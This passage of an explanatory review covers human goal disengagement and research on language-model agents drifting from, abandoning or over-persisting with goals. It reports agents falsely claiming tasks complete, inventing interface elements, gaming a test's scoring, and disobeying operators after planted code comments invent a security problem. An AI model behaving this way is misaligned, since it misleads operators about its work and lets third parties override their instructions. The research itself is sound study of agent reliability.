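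All the participants stated the goal, and half also formed an if-then plan. The table shows how often they chose the early card in the first and last quarters of the trials. It leaves out the control groups for the second and third experiments.

| Experiment | Penalty for the early card | Goal only | Goal and if-then plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 40 women, 64 trials | A burst of white noise | 73.6% → 60.2% | 72.4% → 70.0% |
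| 2: 96 women, 128 trials | Pressing keys 10 to 30 times | 73.4% → 63.4% | 73.8% → 76.6% |
| 3: 99 women, 192 trials | Losing 5 points, against 1 for the later card | 59.9% → 39.0% | 72.1% → 30.5% |

Participants with a plan put up with noise and tedious key-pressing, but they avoided losing points even more strongly than those with only a goal. In the control groups, where the early card carried no penalty or both cards carried the same penalty, the two kinds of participants behaved alike. So the plans did not simply last longer than goals alone.

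The points determined each participant's chance of winning one of five €100 prizes. Someone who started with 1,000 points would have lost 960 by always choosing the early card and 192 by always choosing the later one. Participants therefore had a second goal, winning a prize, that conflicted with being quick. This makes the third experiment more like the invitation to Chicago than like a rise in the fare to New York. Participants who switched to the later card still picked a correct card, only slightly more slowly, so they changed how they did the task but did not abandon it.

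Noise, effort and financial cost differ in kind, so the experiments don't show how much any one of them must increase before people give up. Legrand and colleagues suggest increasing one gradually to find out. They also tested only women, because few men studied at the university. Still, the results are evidence against the view that people stay committed to a goal until they achieve it or it becomes impossible. An if-then plan works more like Bratman's filter with an override, in which only large disturbances affect the plan.

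### Letting go in stages

After the third experiment, participants rated their commitment to being quick on a scale from 1 to 7. In the condition where the early card cost more, the average rating, adjusted for earlier ratings, was 5.80 for participants with a plan and 6.48 for those without one. The participants without a plan had also moved away from the early card, but their stated commitment stayed high.

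*You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022), a review of research on giving up goals, describes how a person can stop working towards a goal but still care about it or keep thinking about it. Researchers call such a goal "frozen". An agent program can delete a goal in one step, but a person may stop acting on a goal, caring about it and thinking about it at different times.

Frozen goals may be harmful. In a study by Hubley and Scholer during the COVID-19 pandemic, people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety. This is a correlation, and anxious people may find it harder to act on their goals. In an experiment by Mayer and Freund, participants withdrew effort from one of two conflicting goals, either for good or with the prospect of returning to it. Both groups felt less conflict afterwards. Those who had only shelved the goal felt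 less regret, and on average it kept more of its value for them. Some of them still lost interest and did not resume the goal when they could.

Kappes and Schattke cite considerable research linking the ability to disengage from goals with well-being. Most of it compares people who find letting go easy with people who find it hard. Such comparisons can't establish that dropping a particular unattainable goal makes someone happier, because a calm temperament might explain both the ease of letting go and the well-being. Having a new goal may help people let go. Achtziger and Gollwitzer describe a 1994 study by Beckmann in which participants stopped dwelling on a poor intelligence-test score only if they expected to take another test. None of the formal rules for dropping a goal requires the agent to replace it.

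### Drift from an instructed goal

A language-model agent usually gets its goal as a command in the system prompt, the text an operator supplies before the work begins. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far agents drift from such a goal. Each agent managed a simulated share portfolio and had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It then received news articles and emails that put pressure on it to pursue the other aim, but none ordered it to change.

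The drift score measures how much pressure reduces the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The experiment covered four models from 2024, with 20 runs in each condition. When the prompt only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents to ignore everything but their goal reduced drift significantly.

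In a harder version, agents had to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to reducing emissions later, and then switch back. This tests whether agents keep pursuing an instrumental goal after it has served its purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no investments that counted as drift in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profit. Agents were worse at selling their old shares than at choosing the right new ones.

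To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead filled the agent's history with meaningless replies, drift grew with the number of replies. This suggests that agents drift because they continue the pattern of their past behaviour, not because the instruction is far back in the text. This explanation remains tentative because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

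Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the share-trading test with models from 2025, using 10 runs each, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had these models take over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its instructions across the share-trading tests. Several of the successors carried on with their predecessor's mistake, although they had invested nothing themselves and so should have been free of the sunk-cost fallacy.

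The results depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where models were told to put insured patients first, most recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Some of the apparent drift also came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed its goal consistently only when explicitly told to use the whole budget, including shares already held, for that goal. In both settings, models chose between only two goals, which is much simpler than most real work.

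Agents can also drift from some goals more readily than from others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on three pairs of conflicting values. The coding agents readily abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy, but resisted abandoning instructions that protected them. Comments in the code were enough to pressure the agents, so someone who can edit the comments could make an agent disobey its operator by inventing a security problem. The tests covered only safety-related values, and the pattern may not hold for others.

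### Stopping too early

*SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses. It measured a task's size by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that passed between a reference program and its tools as the program solved the task. The average share of subgoals completed fell from 90.4% on the smallest tasks, at about 64,000 tokens, to 46.8% on the largest, at about a million.

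Many agents stopped while they still had tool calls left. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, the share that ended with less than a quarter of the subgoals done and more than half the permitted tool calls unused rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54.0% on the largest. The test software condensed an agent's history once it reached about 200,000 tokens, so on large tasks an agent may have lost track of what remained.

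*BABA-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents act as advocates for patients, had a similar result. Of 1,053 incomplete runs, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished when required work remained, and only 219 reached the limit on actions. Almost all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work.

An agent may stop early because it wrongly believes that it has achieved its goal, rather than because it has dropped the goal. Even a blindly committed agent would stop in that case. Agents in *BABA-Bench* often reported that a case was complete when it wasn't. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which tested 17 models on long computing tasks, likewise attributes many early exits to agents checking their own work poorly.

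An agent may also stop because it is waiting for permission. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), where agents had to build whole software projects, Qwen3-Thinking declared itself finished too early in 49.0% of 104 tasks, while GPT-5 tended to stop and ask whether to proceed. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which a model that was told to carry out a research project produced a hypothesis, said it was ready for the next instruction, and stopped after about 65 seconds. Waiting like this looks more like suspending a goal than dropping it. Clearer authority to continue would help an agent that is waiting, whereas better checking would help one that is wrong about its progress.

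### Persisting with impossible tasks

Agents also carry on when they should stop. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used. This produced 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible, and human checkers confirmed that about 94% of a sample were. Nine models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply "STOP" if it wasn't.

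GPT-5.5 wrongly continued with 23.5% of the impossible tasks on average, and Qwen3.5-9B, the worst model, with 73.9%. A model that always stopped would score a perfect 0%, so success on the original tasks matters too. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 51.1% of those, compared with 59.6% for the best model, so its lower rate of wrongly continuing was not just the result of stopping on every task. Splitting the job between a planning agent and an executing agent cut the average rate of wrongly continuing from 54.6% to 17.5%.

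The test has agents judge feasibility at the outset, so it measures how they screen goals more directly than how they drop goals they are already pursuing. An agent not prompted to consider feasibility might do worse. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes agents that saw clear signs that a task was impossible but invented buttons that weren't on the screen, skipped steps or reported success.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) tested both errors together, using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and hold back on the other. The 17 models tested handled both tasks correctly in 33.0% to 59.5% of pairs. On average, they were 21 percentage points better at acting correctly than at holding back.

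Agents both give up too soon and persist too long. Many of these failures seem to come from their beliefs rather than their commitment strategies. An agent that can't tell whether it has finished or can finish will make both mistakes under any strategy.

Training an agent to persist has mixed effects. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared agents trained with different horizon settings. Those with the longest setting recovered better from setbacks, but they kept working on problems they had already solved and sometimes broke a working solution. On one task, the agent with the longest setting succeeded in three of eight attempts, compared with five of eight for an agent with a medium setting, and took nearly twice as many steps. Eight attempts are too few to establish the size of the effect.

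### Whether a language model has goals

All these studies describe language models as having goals. One can object that the word only summarises the models' behaviour, just as it does when people ascribe the goal of storing coffee to a cup. Arike and colleagues accept this limit and make no claims about what happens inside the model. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a complex system as a rational agent when this helps to predict its behaviour. Their results give the objection some support, since an agent that repeats its earlier trades because they form a pattern will look committed to a goal until its task requires something different.

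Adopting or dropping a goal is a change that can show in an agent's behaviour, whatever its inner cause. Menon and colleagues had an agent maximise profit for 15 steps, then replaced the system prompt with one that told it to minimise emissions. They counted the new goal as adopted if the agent's average drift from profit over the next ten steps was above 0.8. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, although the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched. Almost every run followed one goal or the other completely, so the result hardly depends on the exact threshold.

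This reply seems right about whether an instruction changes what an agent pursues, but less convincing about why an agent fails to change. As Menon and colleagues point out, the models that carried on may not have registered the new prompt, or may have given more weight to their earlier conduct. In the terms used for norms, the first is a failure to recognise a command and the second is a refusal to accept it. Asking the agent to state its goal helps a little. In the experiments by Arike and colleagues, models that drifted more also stated the wrong goal more often. But stating a goal is also behaviour, and a model could produce the statement by continuing the same pattern.

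A better test is to block the agent's usual method and offer an unfamiliar one. An agent with a goal should switch to the new method, while one that only continues a pattern should keep trying the old one or stop. Even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent wants anything the way a person does, but the rules for adopting and dropping goals don't depend on that. Psychologists face a milder version of the same problem, since the card players who stopped choosing the early card still said they were committed to being quick.

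Behaviour is a weaker guide to how a goal formed. Suppose an agent told to pass a test starts trying to find out how the examiners score it. This shows that the agent can pursue an aim absent from its instructions, but not that it has acquired a new final goal, because learning the scoring system is an obvious means to passing, and Dignum and Conte's rule would generate it as a candidate. The examiners could test whether the aim is instrumental by cancelling the test and seeing whether the agent keeps looking. If it stops, the aim was probably instrumental. If it continues, it may now be pursuing the aim for its own sake, or it may only be repeating what it did before.
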